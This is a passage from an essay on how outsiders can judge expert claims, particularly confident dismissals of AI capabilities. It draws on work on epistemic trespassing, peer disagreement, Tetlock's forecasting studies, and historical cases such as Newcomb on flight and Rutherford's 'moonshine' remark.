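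Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but it isn't obvious how a novice could check whether an expert has been right. His solution is that anyone may later be able to assess a statement that only an expert can assess today. Hardly anyone can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there will be able to see for themselves on the day. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether her car starts after a repair. Once she has found one good mechanic, she also has some reason to trust the people that mechanic trained or recommends.

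Luck can't easily explain a record like this when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor repeatedly picks the right drug out of thousands. A run of correct dismissals is much weaker evidence, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed. Many claims about AI can be checked within months, which makes it easier to build up a record. But the record has to be on the right kind of question. LeCun's work on neural networks is an excellent record of building things, which is different from a record of predicting what other people's systems will do.

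### Which field does the question belong to?

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks the evidence or the skill to interpret it.

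Trespassing is hard to avoid because so many questions need more than one field. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions, and gives the example of what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on. "Can this model do research mathematics?" is another, because answering it means answering several narrower questions:

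- Is the proof correct, is it new, and does the result matter? This is a question for mathematicians, preferably ones who have worked on the same problem.
- Did the model find the proof itself, or was something close to it in the training data? How many attempts and how much human help did it need, and would it do as well on other problems? Here the listener needs somebody who knows how to test models and has seen the records.
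- If this model can't do it, will one be able to by next year? That is a forecasting question, and knowing a lot of number theory may not help much.

A mathematician who has read a model's failed proof is an excellent judge of that failure, but she may not know how often the model fails or whether it would have succeeded with more computing time. A machine-learning researcher may know exactly how the model was trained and be unable to tell a deep lemma from a routine one. Two people who agree about all of this can still disagree about whether the model does research, because no single field defines the word.

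Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as most scientists would say of astrology. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence already settles the matter, though if it did, the dispute would probably have ended. The third is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the other field, and Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common excuses.

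Psychologists have studied when skills carry over from one task to another, and the results aren't encouraging for experts who judge questions outside their field. In an experiment from 1908, which others repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, but that was nearly the same task. In a later experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. When researchers told middle-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

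Ballantyne also treats expertise as relative to a time. An AI researcher whose intuitions come from the systems of ten years ago could therefore become a kind of trespasser without changing fields.

Experts can avoid trespassing on another field by learning it, working with somebody who knows it, or making a conditional claim, such as "if the proof is correct and nobody helped, then this is research". Levy and Varley think in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they argue that this doesn't justify trespassing, because the trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how. A mathematician who takes the views of people who test models very seriously is in a much better position to judge a model than one who has never heard of them.

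Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* summarises Ballantyne's paper as an argument that people should stay in their lane, and asks who gets to draw the lanes. The summary is a little unfair to Ballantyne, who suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions. But the question about who draws the lanes is a good one for AI, because machine-learning researchers could claim that every question about AI is theirs.

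An outsider can also learn a great deal about a field without being able to do the work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), distinguish *contributory* expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional* expertise, the ability to talk about it as its members do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins.

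This makes fluent talk poor evidence that someone can do a field's work. It also means a critic who has never trained a model may understand models well enough to judge arguments about them. Collins and Evans think this ability comes from long immersion among the people who do the work, so a listener might ask whether a mathematician who dismisses AI has spent time with people who build and test it.

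### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

Track records help outsiders only in fields whose results they can see. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such fields "obvious". Planes rarely fall out of the sky, so someone who knows nothing about aeronautics can trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give each other. Other fields, such as number theory, are "subtle". Nguyen can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Sometimes an outsider can check a subtle field through an obvious one. Nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physics, so an outsider has some reason to trust particle physicists.

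A subtle field with no such link is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can identify other experts. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. He also describes "cognitive swamps", fields that outsiders can check in principle but not easily, and suggests that high-end finance was like this before the mortgage crash. When a developer hasn't released a model, outsiders are in a similar position until somebody independent can run it.

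In mathematics, a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language, so an outsider doesn't have to choose between two mathematicians who disagree about whether the steps are valid. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem, and the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

Claims that a model really understands something are closer to an island. Nguyen points out that people with different views on such a subject will choose different experts, so they can't settle the dispute by consulting one. Someone whose judgement is slightly off will choose advisers who share the fault, and their advice will make it worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it doesn't require laziness or bad faith. Somebody who believes that language models only recombine text may find the researchers who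 agree with her the most perceptive, read what they recommend, and end up more certain. The same can happen to someone who believes that the models think.

Expert advice can still be useful here. If an adviser keeps raising arguments that the listener hadn't thought of, and on reflection she finds them better than her own, she has good reason to think that he understands the subject better than she does. But to judge the arguments, she has to know something about the subject already.

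### Experts who don't give their reasons

Sometimes an expert gives no argument that anybody could assess. *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* (Boyd, 2023) gives two examples. A report by the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy, and dozens of news outlets repeated the figure. As its basis, the report cited a "proprietary database" and the experience of more than 100 unnamed experts. In the other example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that there was maybe a 50/50 chance of catastrophe shortly after AI reaches the human level.

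Boyd accepts that it's often reasonable to take an expert's word without examining the evidence, but he objects when nobody could examine it. Outsiders identify experts partly by whether they give reasons and respond to criticism, and a bare number does neither. Bare numbers also make trespassers harder to spot. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, received wide coverage for saying he had warned everybody about AI in 1984. If no one explains their reasoning, readers may struggle to see why Christiano's opinion should count for more than Cameron's.

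The objection is weaker when the expert has a good record. Few people ask a weather forecaster to explain a 30% chance of rain, because she has made thousands of forecasts and anyone can count how often it rained. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so Christiano's reasons matter much more. He had published a breakdown of his probabilities that April, but it distinguished the possible outcomes more than it argued for the numbers. The same standard applies to an expert who says without explanation that AI will *never* do something. Unless he has a record on similar questions, the listener has little to go on except his credentials.

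### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two peers study a claim about AI, and one ends up 80% confident and the other 40%. Should either of them change their confidence because they disagree?

Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that people should become less confident in a judgment when someone equally reliable disagrees. In "Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News" (2007), Christensen imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. It seems clear that the first should become much less confident in $43. She can't use her own answer as evidence that her friend made a mistake, because the disagreement puts her calculation in doubt. Elga's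 "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) adds that if she could favour her own answer every time, after enough disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge, with no evidence except that they had disagreed.

Thomas Kelly disagreed in "The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement" (2005). He thinks what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one of two peers has read it correctly, the other's mistake doesn't make that reading less reasonable. He later allowed that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but denied that averaging the two opinions is always right. Suppose the evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim, and two careless peers arrive at 70% and 90%. It would be odd if 80% became the reasonable opinion just because they averaged their estimates.

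Kelly is surely right that averaging two bad readings of the evidence doesn't produce a good one. But the peer who has misread it feels just as sure as the one who hasn't, so the advice to stick to the correct reading is hard to follow.

Unlike either peer, a novice has no reading of the evidence to stick to. If she can't find any difference between the two experts, 60% is a sensible estimate, provided they have judged the same evidence. If both experts instead started at 5%, and each reached 20% because of a different, independent piece of evidence, she should combine the two pieces and arrive at about 54%.

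The debate matters more for the experts. If Elga and Christensen are right, a researcher shouldn't call something impossible when colleagues he considers his equals think it will probably happen. He can avoid this conclusion by denying that they are his equals. Elga accepts that this is often reasonable in messy disputes such as abortion, where two people disagree about so many connected questions that neither thinks the other is as likely to be right. LeCun and Agüera y Arcas may be in that situation, since they also disagree about what intelligence is. But either of them could make this argument, and a listener has no reason to accept it from one and not the other.

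### Should an outsider just follow the consensus?

"In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" (2017), by Gregory Lewis, a doctor who posted on the forum LessWrong as Thrasymachus, extended this reasoning to nearly everything. Lewis argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of an equally good judge, and less than that of a better one. In practice this means finding the people who know most about a question and believing what they agree on. If they disagree, one shouldn't be confident in any answer.

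His best argument is statistical. If people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, averaging *n* opinions divides the typical error by the square root of *n*. The average of ten people's opinions is about three times as accurate as one person's opinion, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. The gain is much smaller when people make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.25, averaging a hundred experts' opinions only halves the error, though that is still a large improvement over trusting one's own opinion.

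Lewis also addresses the excuses people make for ignoring experts. A student who has taken one economics course may think she has an unanswerable argument against the minimum wage. Economists know that argument, and presumably other relevant things, and a poll of 38 of them found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers jobs. Lewis replies "How are you better?" to people who say the experts are biased. An amateur may have the same biases and know less. Someone who thinks LLMs obviously can't reason because they only predict the next word might consider that the researchers who disagree have heard that argument too.

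If everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything, so Lewis recommends keeping two probabilities for a claim. One reflects only a person's own assessment, and the other also takes everyone else's views into account. He thinks the first is usually more helpful to publish. Suppose three peers privately arrive at 80%, 40% and 40%, an average of 53%. If the second peer has already moved to 60% out of respect for the first, an outsider who averages their stated opinions gets 60%, because she has counted the first peer's view one and a half times.

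The hardest step is choosing the experts. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives would soon become many times more powerful. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He admits that deciding which field a question belongs to can require studying the subject itself, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. The same problem arises when someone asks whether an AI model can do research mathematics.

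Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which attacks a broader family of modest views, argues that institutions can fail in ways an outsider can predict. If a share is overpriced, people who notice can profit by selling it, which brings the price down. An amateur therefore shouldn't expect to beat the market, and Lewis agrees. But nobody can profit in the same way from noticing that a central bank has the wrong policy, and the officials who set the policy may lose nothing by being wrong. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. The bank changed course in 2013, and he took the growth that followed as support for his view. That growth is weak evidence because it is a single episode with many possible causes, but his explanation of why the error could last doesn't depend on it.

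He doesn't expect outsiders to make many discoveries of their own. He thinks they can much more often pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts, if they can follow the arguments reasonably well and have strong clues about who is reliable. That brings him closer to Goldman than his reputation as a contrarian suggests.

Lewis argues that a flawed institution can still know more than its critics. Drug companies distort research, but it's easier to get good results for a drug that works than for one that doesn't. He also says that the people with the best reputations for being right against the consensus seem to him wrong more often than not, although he gives no count.

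How much an outsider should trust an expert consensus may depend on the claim. Anybody with access to a released model can test whether it does a particular task and publish the result, so a false consensus about that shouldn't last long, and an outsider would be rash to reject it. When no test can settle a claim, or none will for decades, experts' mistakes aren't corrected this way. An outsider should trust their consensus less on those claims, but she has no better way to correct her own mistakes.

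## In which fields does expertise make judgement more accurate?

Long experience makes professionals excellent judges in some fields but helps little in others. In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau looked for the reason in the tasks they do, which he thought earlier researchers had neglected. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

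The professions whose experts judge accurately tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback. Shanteau also thought that people judge things more accurately when those things stay the same. Prestige and length of training don't explain the difference between professions, since a psychiatrist trains for far longer than a grain inspector.

He used this to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people like clinical psychologists and found little skill, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people like physicists and found a lot.

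Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of his lists, because they are good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think that nearly all professionals have it. If they are right, a listener learns little from hearing that somebody is an expert on AI unless she also knows which judgements about AI that person has had a chance to practise.

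### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together. Klein had studied fire commanders, who make good decisions with no time to compare options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem, though Klein had guessed that they would compare two. His fellow researchers studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't say at first how they knew, but by asking about particular cases, the researchers found a set of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature.

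As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate, an experience he called the *illusion of validity*.

The two men agreed that both stories make sense if a skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and memory supplies the answer. This requires two things:

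- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn those signs, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill shows over time. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked out and his predictions seemed to be correct.

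When the available signs predict an outcome only weakly, a simple formula often does better than a professional. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no clear difference. In another study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula for each clinician, based on how much weight that clinician gave to each part of the test. On new patients, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They did better because they were consistent, whereas a clinician may give different answers about the same patient on different days.

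### Tetlock's study of political experts

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 volunteers earned their living by commenting or giving advice on politics and economics. According to Louis Menand's review, quoted in *The Limits of Expertise* (The Scholar's Stage), they forecast events both inside and outside their specialities. The questions included whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether Canada would break up.

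Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then scored everyone on calibration and discrimination. Accounts of the study put the number of forecasts at either 82,361 or about 28,000. The larger number probably counts all three probabilities for each question, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

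The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, but they barely beat someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance, and formal statistical models beat everybody. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the average expert also did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same.

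An expert on politics can score worse at forecasting than someone who knows nothing about it. Suppose each question has three possible outcomes, and the expert always gives all ten points to one of them. She is right half the time, well above the one in three she would get by guessing. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes so heavily that she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat a person who always spreads the points evenly. She would have done better to give her favourite outcome five points.

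Experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helps, but they were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that the benefit of extra knowledge runs out quickly. He saw no reason to think that distinguished political scientists read a new situation better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*. Specialists also overestimated the chance of change by more than well-read non-specialists did, according to a review by the investment site CXO Advisory.

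In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the often-repeated claim that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They also report results for questions from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could score fully until 2022. Specialists on nuclear weapons were more accurate than other forecasters about which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 or 25 years, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On questions about secession and changes to borders, there was no real difference between specialists (0.097) and the others (0.092).

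Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", but the nuclear results count against that as a general rule. A country that wants a bomb usually has to run a weapons programme for years, which may give specialists signs to recognise. The evidence is thin, though, because only fifteen of the forecasters were nuclear specialists and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status.

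Econlib (2005) objected that Tetlock's original work showed experts to be overconfident on controversial questions but didn't test them on the core findings of their fields. That seems right, since an economist may be poor at forecasting growth and still be reliable about what happens when a government fixes the price of bread. But the objection gives little support to confident dismissals of AI, because most of them concern matters on which researchers disagree.

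### Foxes, hedgehogs and television

Tetlock found that better forecasters did differ from worse ones in their style of thinking. He named two styles using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. *Hedgehogs* try to explain everything with one big idea, while *foxes* know many small things, draw on several kinds of evidence and distrust grand theories. Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much, while hedgehogs clearly lost to both.

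Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Before an event, Tetlock asked experts how likely each outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should lower their confidence in their view when the outcome surprised them. Collins reports that foxes made about 59% of the required reduction and hedgehogs about 19%. If the required drop was from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would drop to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%.

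Some hedgehogs even became surer of their original view after the evidence went against it.

The experts audiences hear most often may be among the worst forecasters. CXO Advisory reports that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because producers prefer guests who sound certain or because fame makes people surer of themselves. Either way, people who get their experts from television will hear more overconfident ones than if they picked experts at random.

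### How often did the "impossible" happen?

When Tetlock's experts declared an event impossible or nearly impossible, it happened 15% of the time, according to David Epstein in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). When they called something a sure thing, it failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner, gives the same 15% for events that the experts thought had little or no chance.

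Rounding explains some of this. On a ten-point scale, an expert who thinks an event has a 4% chance will probably give it zero. But if the experts had been well calibrated, the events they gave zero would have happened at most about 5% of the time. Even if the 15% figure also covers events they gave one point, no more than about 10% of the two groups combined should have happened.

The figure converts to a likelihood ratio like those of critics A and B. One of the three outcomes in each question had to happen, so an outcome picked at random had a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. Among outcomes that an expert called impossible or nearly so, the odds were 15 to 85. Dividing these odds by 1 to 2 gives "impossible" a ratio of about 0.35, which makes it stronger evidence than A's dismissals (0.63) and much weaker evidence than B's (0.11).

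That may overstate how much the experts add, because anyone who reads a newspaper can rule out some outcomes herself. If she already gave the outcomes they called impossible a 20% chance, hearing the experts would lower her estimate only to 15%, and the ratio would be about 0.7.

By the same method, "sure thing" had a ratio of a little under 6. So for a listener who starts at one in three, a confident yes from these experts was stronger evidence than a confident no. There is no reason to expect the same numbers in AI, but they show how far from impossible something can be when a serious group of professionals calls it "impossible", even with a researcher writing down their answers.

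### Why people feel sure and why others believe them

Gardner and Tetlock say that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated groups psychologists have studied. Both make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. In such fields, someone who says she is sure usually has good reason to be.

Elsewhere, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel sure when their information fits together well, whatever its quality. Five weak reasons that all support the same conclusion can feel more convincing than one strong reason and one awkward exception. People also can't tell by how an intuition feels whether it comes from long practice or a rough shortcut, because both simply come to mind.

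Faulty memory can also keep experts from learning from their mistakes. Menand reports that after an event, the experts Tetlock studied routinely misremembered the probability they had given it. Collins says that many claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. When experts did admit a miss, they often said that their prediction had nearly come true.

People who feel sure also sound sure, and Kahneman and Klein think that listeners are then likely to trust them too much. In everyday life confidence is often informative, since a friend who is certain that the shop closes at six has probably seen the sign. But certainty can also come from a tidy theory, and listeners can't tell the difference, nor usually can the speakers themselves.

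Listeners also want an answer, even an unreliable one. Gardner and Tetlock describe how Kenneth Arrow, the future Nobel laureate, found during the Second World War that the US Army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned his superiors, he was told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) makes a similar point about the public, saying that few people want to believe a coin would do as well as an accredited expert on the big questions. An expert who says AI will "never" do something gives an audience something to plan with, unlike one who says "perhaps 20% by 2030".

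### Which judgements about AI get feedback?

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that an AI researcher could judge one question very well and another no better than an informed outsider would.

An engineer who has to predict whether next week's training run will work can often learn within hours or days if a setting is badly wrong. Training a model means adjusting it repeatedly to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and she can watch whether the errors fall. Over a few years she may see hundreds of small runs, many differing from the last in only one or two ways. Her position is quite close to a fire commander's. If she says that a run will fail and can't explain why, her colleagues should probably listen.

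Her skill will be narrower than it looks to outsiders. The largest runs take months and cost so much that few people see more than a handful. She may be very good at predicting whether the errors will fall but much worse at predicting what the finished model can do. Because companies keep most of these results private, a listener usually can't check how often she has been right.

Researchers who forecast next year's benchmark scores get feedback too, but slowly. The result is clear as long as the forecaster names the benchmark, the score and the harness. A researcher who makes one such forecast a year gets ten results in a decade, and by the tenth the systems and the tests have changed. She can learn faster by forecasting many benchmarks at once and writing down her probabilities, so that she can't misremember them.

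People can be skilled at forecasting events as much as a year away. The questions in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won were generally about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and some people did consistently well. Researchers have since scored specialists' forecasts of AI progress too. Based on the two conditions alone, a specialist would be expected to beat somebody who knows nothing about AI, but not necessarily somebody who has studied AI systems' recent scores and extended the trend.

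The success of the more-of-the-same rule in Tetlock's study doesn't support people who dismiss AI. In politics, more of the same usually means that the government stays in power and the border stays where it is. In AI, it could mean that next year's systems will do what this year's do, or that they will improve as much as this year's did. Extending the trend gives the second prediction, while a flat denial usually amounts to something like the first. Kahneman and Klein warn that changing conditions can make any formula obsolete, so the trend rule can fail too.

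Some experts make claims about what a method can never do, such as Yann LeCun's view that large language models won't lead to human-like intelligence. Nobody can develop this kind of judgement through repeated feedback on similar cases, because a researcher may make only a few such claims in a career, time can't confirm the true ones, and refuting a false one may take decades.

The claim may still be true, and LeCun may still have special insight. A researcher may also have a good argument, and the best kind is a proof, which doesn't depend on anybody's intuition. A physicist who rejects a perpetual-motion machine is in nearly as strong a position, because physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many other settings. Machine learning seems to have few such principles about what a trained system can't do.

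The record of other long-range forecasts doesn't settle how good such judgements are either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible are just lists of forecasts that turned out well or badly.

Experts who are good at one kind of judgement can become too confident about another. Kahneman and Klein describe financial professionals and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions and very little on long-term ones. Their success with short-term questions makes them feel sure about their long-term judgements too. An AI researcher who is right every week about training runs could easily feel equally sure about the limits of the whole method, and listeners could easily trust him equally on both.

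Feedback can also mislead experts in AI, much as it misled the physician with the unwashed hands. If the head of a laboratory thinks an approach is hopeless, she won't give anyone the money or computing time to try it. The approach then produces no results, which seems to confirm her view. An enthusiast who funds only one approach can be misled in the same way, because all the progress he sees comes from that approach.

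Experience can even be a handicap when the subject changes quickly. At a forecasting seminar published by Edge (2015), one speaker recalled John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, observing that the analysts who were quickest to see that East Germany was falling apart were new to the subject, and that the veterans were the slowest. Veteran AI researchers could have the same trouble. But this is only one man's recollection, and the quickest analysts weren't necessarily the most accurate, because someone who expects every government to collapse will also be early to notice when one does.

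## How often have famous expert dismissals of technology and science been wrong?

Nobody knows how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a scientific or technical claim, although the best-known rule on the subject says that they usually are. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed it in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. If a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but if he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong. (In physics, Clarke added, "elderly" means over thirty.)

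Clarke thought failed dismissals came in two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the critic has all the relevant facts but can't see what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, a decisive fact is still missing, and the critic doesn't allow for somebody finding it. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years chemists were working it out from starlight.

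Most of the failures of nerve that Clarke describes in a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) concern flight and rockets. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth. Nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that reaching the Moon was basically impossible. But a rocket burns most of its fuel near the Earth, and only what is left has to escape. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a Moon rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried there and back. Clarke put the real figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and a very slow acceleration.

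### Newcomb on the flying machine

Simon Newcomb was among the most famous American astronomers of his time. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he published an essay on flying machines. A full-size one built by Samuel Langley had just failed. Newcomb wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry men long distances through the air, and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He later included the essay in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

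People often change the sentence when they quote it. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* put "I consider" in front of it and said that Newcomb had called the aeroplane a mechanical absurdity. Today in Science History leaves out the words "of any physical fact". Many lists credit him with a blunter line, that such flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but it appears in neither this essay nor his 1901 one. Short versions also tend to drop the word "known", though Newcomb thought a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some new force, might make flight possible.

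Newcomb had already given his main reason in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The rule about size is true, but it doesn't set the size at which a machine can no longer fly, and Newcomb never calculated that limit. He also admitted that the rule applied only to machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could change the design instead of enlarging it. The Wrights used spruce, cotton cloth, wire and a small petrol engine, all of which were known in 1903. Their longest flight that December covered only 852 feet, which was arguably not one of the "long distances"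 Newcomb had in mind, but by October 1905 they had flown 24 miles.

Clarke calls this a failure of nerve, but he also says that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics, which makes it sound more like the mistake of an expert judging a field outside his own. Clarke exaggerates when he says that scientists were almost unanimous against the aeroplane. Langley, who was also an astronomer and ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model weighing more than twenty pounds for over half a mile in 1896. He wrote afterwards that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight", in an article excerpted by the Library of America (2013).

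### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Reports of what he said differ in ways that affect whether he was wrong:

- *The Times*, as Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes it, had him calling the method "very poor and inefficient" and saying that anyone who looked for power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine".
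- Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".
- A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) said that experiments had *proved* such hopes to be moonshine.
- His biographer A. S. Eve has him saying that we were not likely ever to control atomic energy to any commercial extent.
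- A physicist's much later recollection, on Web of Stories, has him calling the people who believed in it complete fools.

Rutherford had good reasons for his dismissal. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each successful hit released about 17 times the energy of a million-volt proton. But he later said that only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. At those rates, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as the reactions released. He was right about this method, and his remark is true in the versions limited to present means but false in the version with "ever".

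Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London and thought about it as he walked. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. He realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could strike another atom and the process would sustain itself, in what physicists call a chain reaction. As Europhysics News (2011) points out, Rutherford's remark holds for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction.

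Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. When he visited Rutherford, he suggested a different scheme that used protons, and he told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out. His 1934 patent application relied on beryllium and on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that dismissing the patent at the time was completely reasonable. Szilard himself asked the British Admiralty to withdraw it in the last days of 1938, just as chemists in Berlin were discovering that neutrons split uranium. A month later he cabled London to ignore his request. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

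Rutherford's view was less fixed than the famous remark suggests. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. That is possible, but years earlier Rutherford had told a friend privately that he slept soundly because atoms would have blown up long ago if they could.

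Other physicists also sounded surer than they were. Enrico Fermi responded "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi put the chance at 10%. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard that uranium had split, he "proved" that this was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a screen, changed his mind, and was soon talking about bombs.

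### Wegener and the drifting continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. His evidence was that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, that fossils of the same extinct reptiles and plants are found on both sides of the Atlantic, and that places that are now hot have traces of ancient glaciers.

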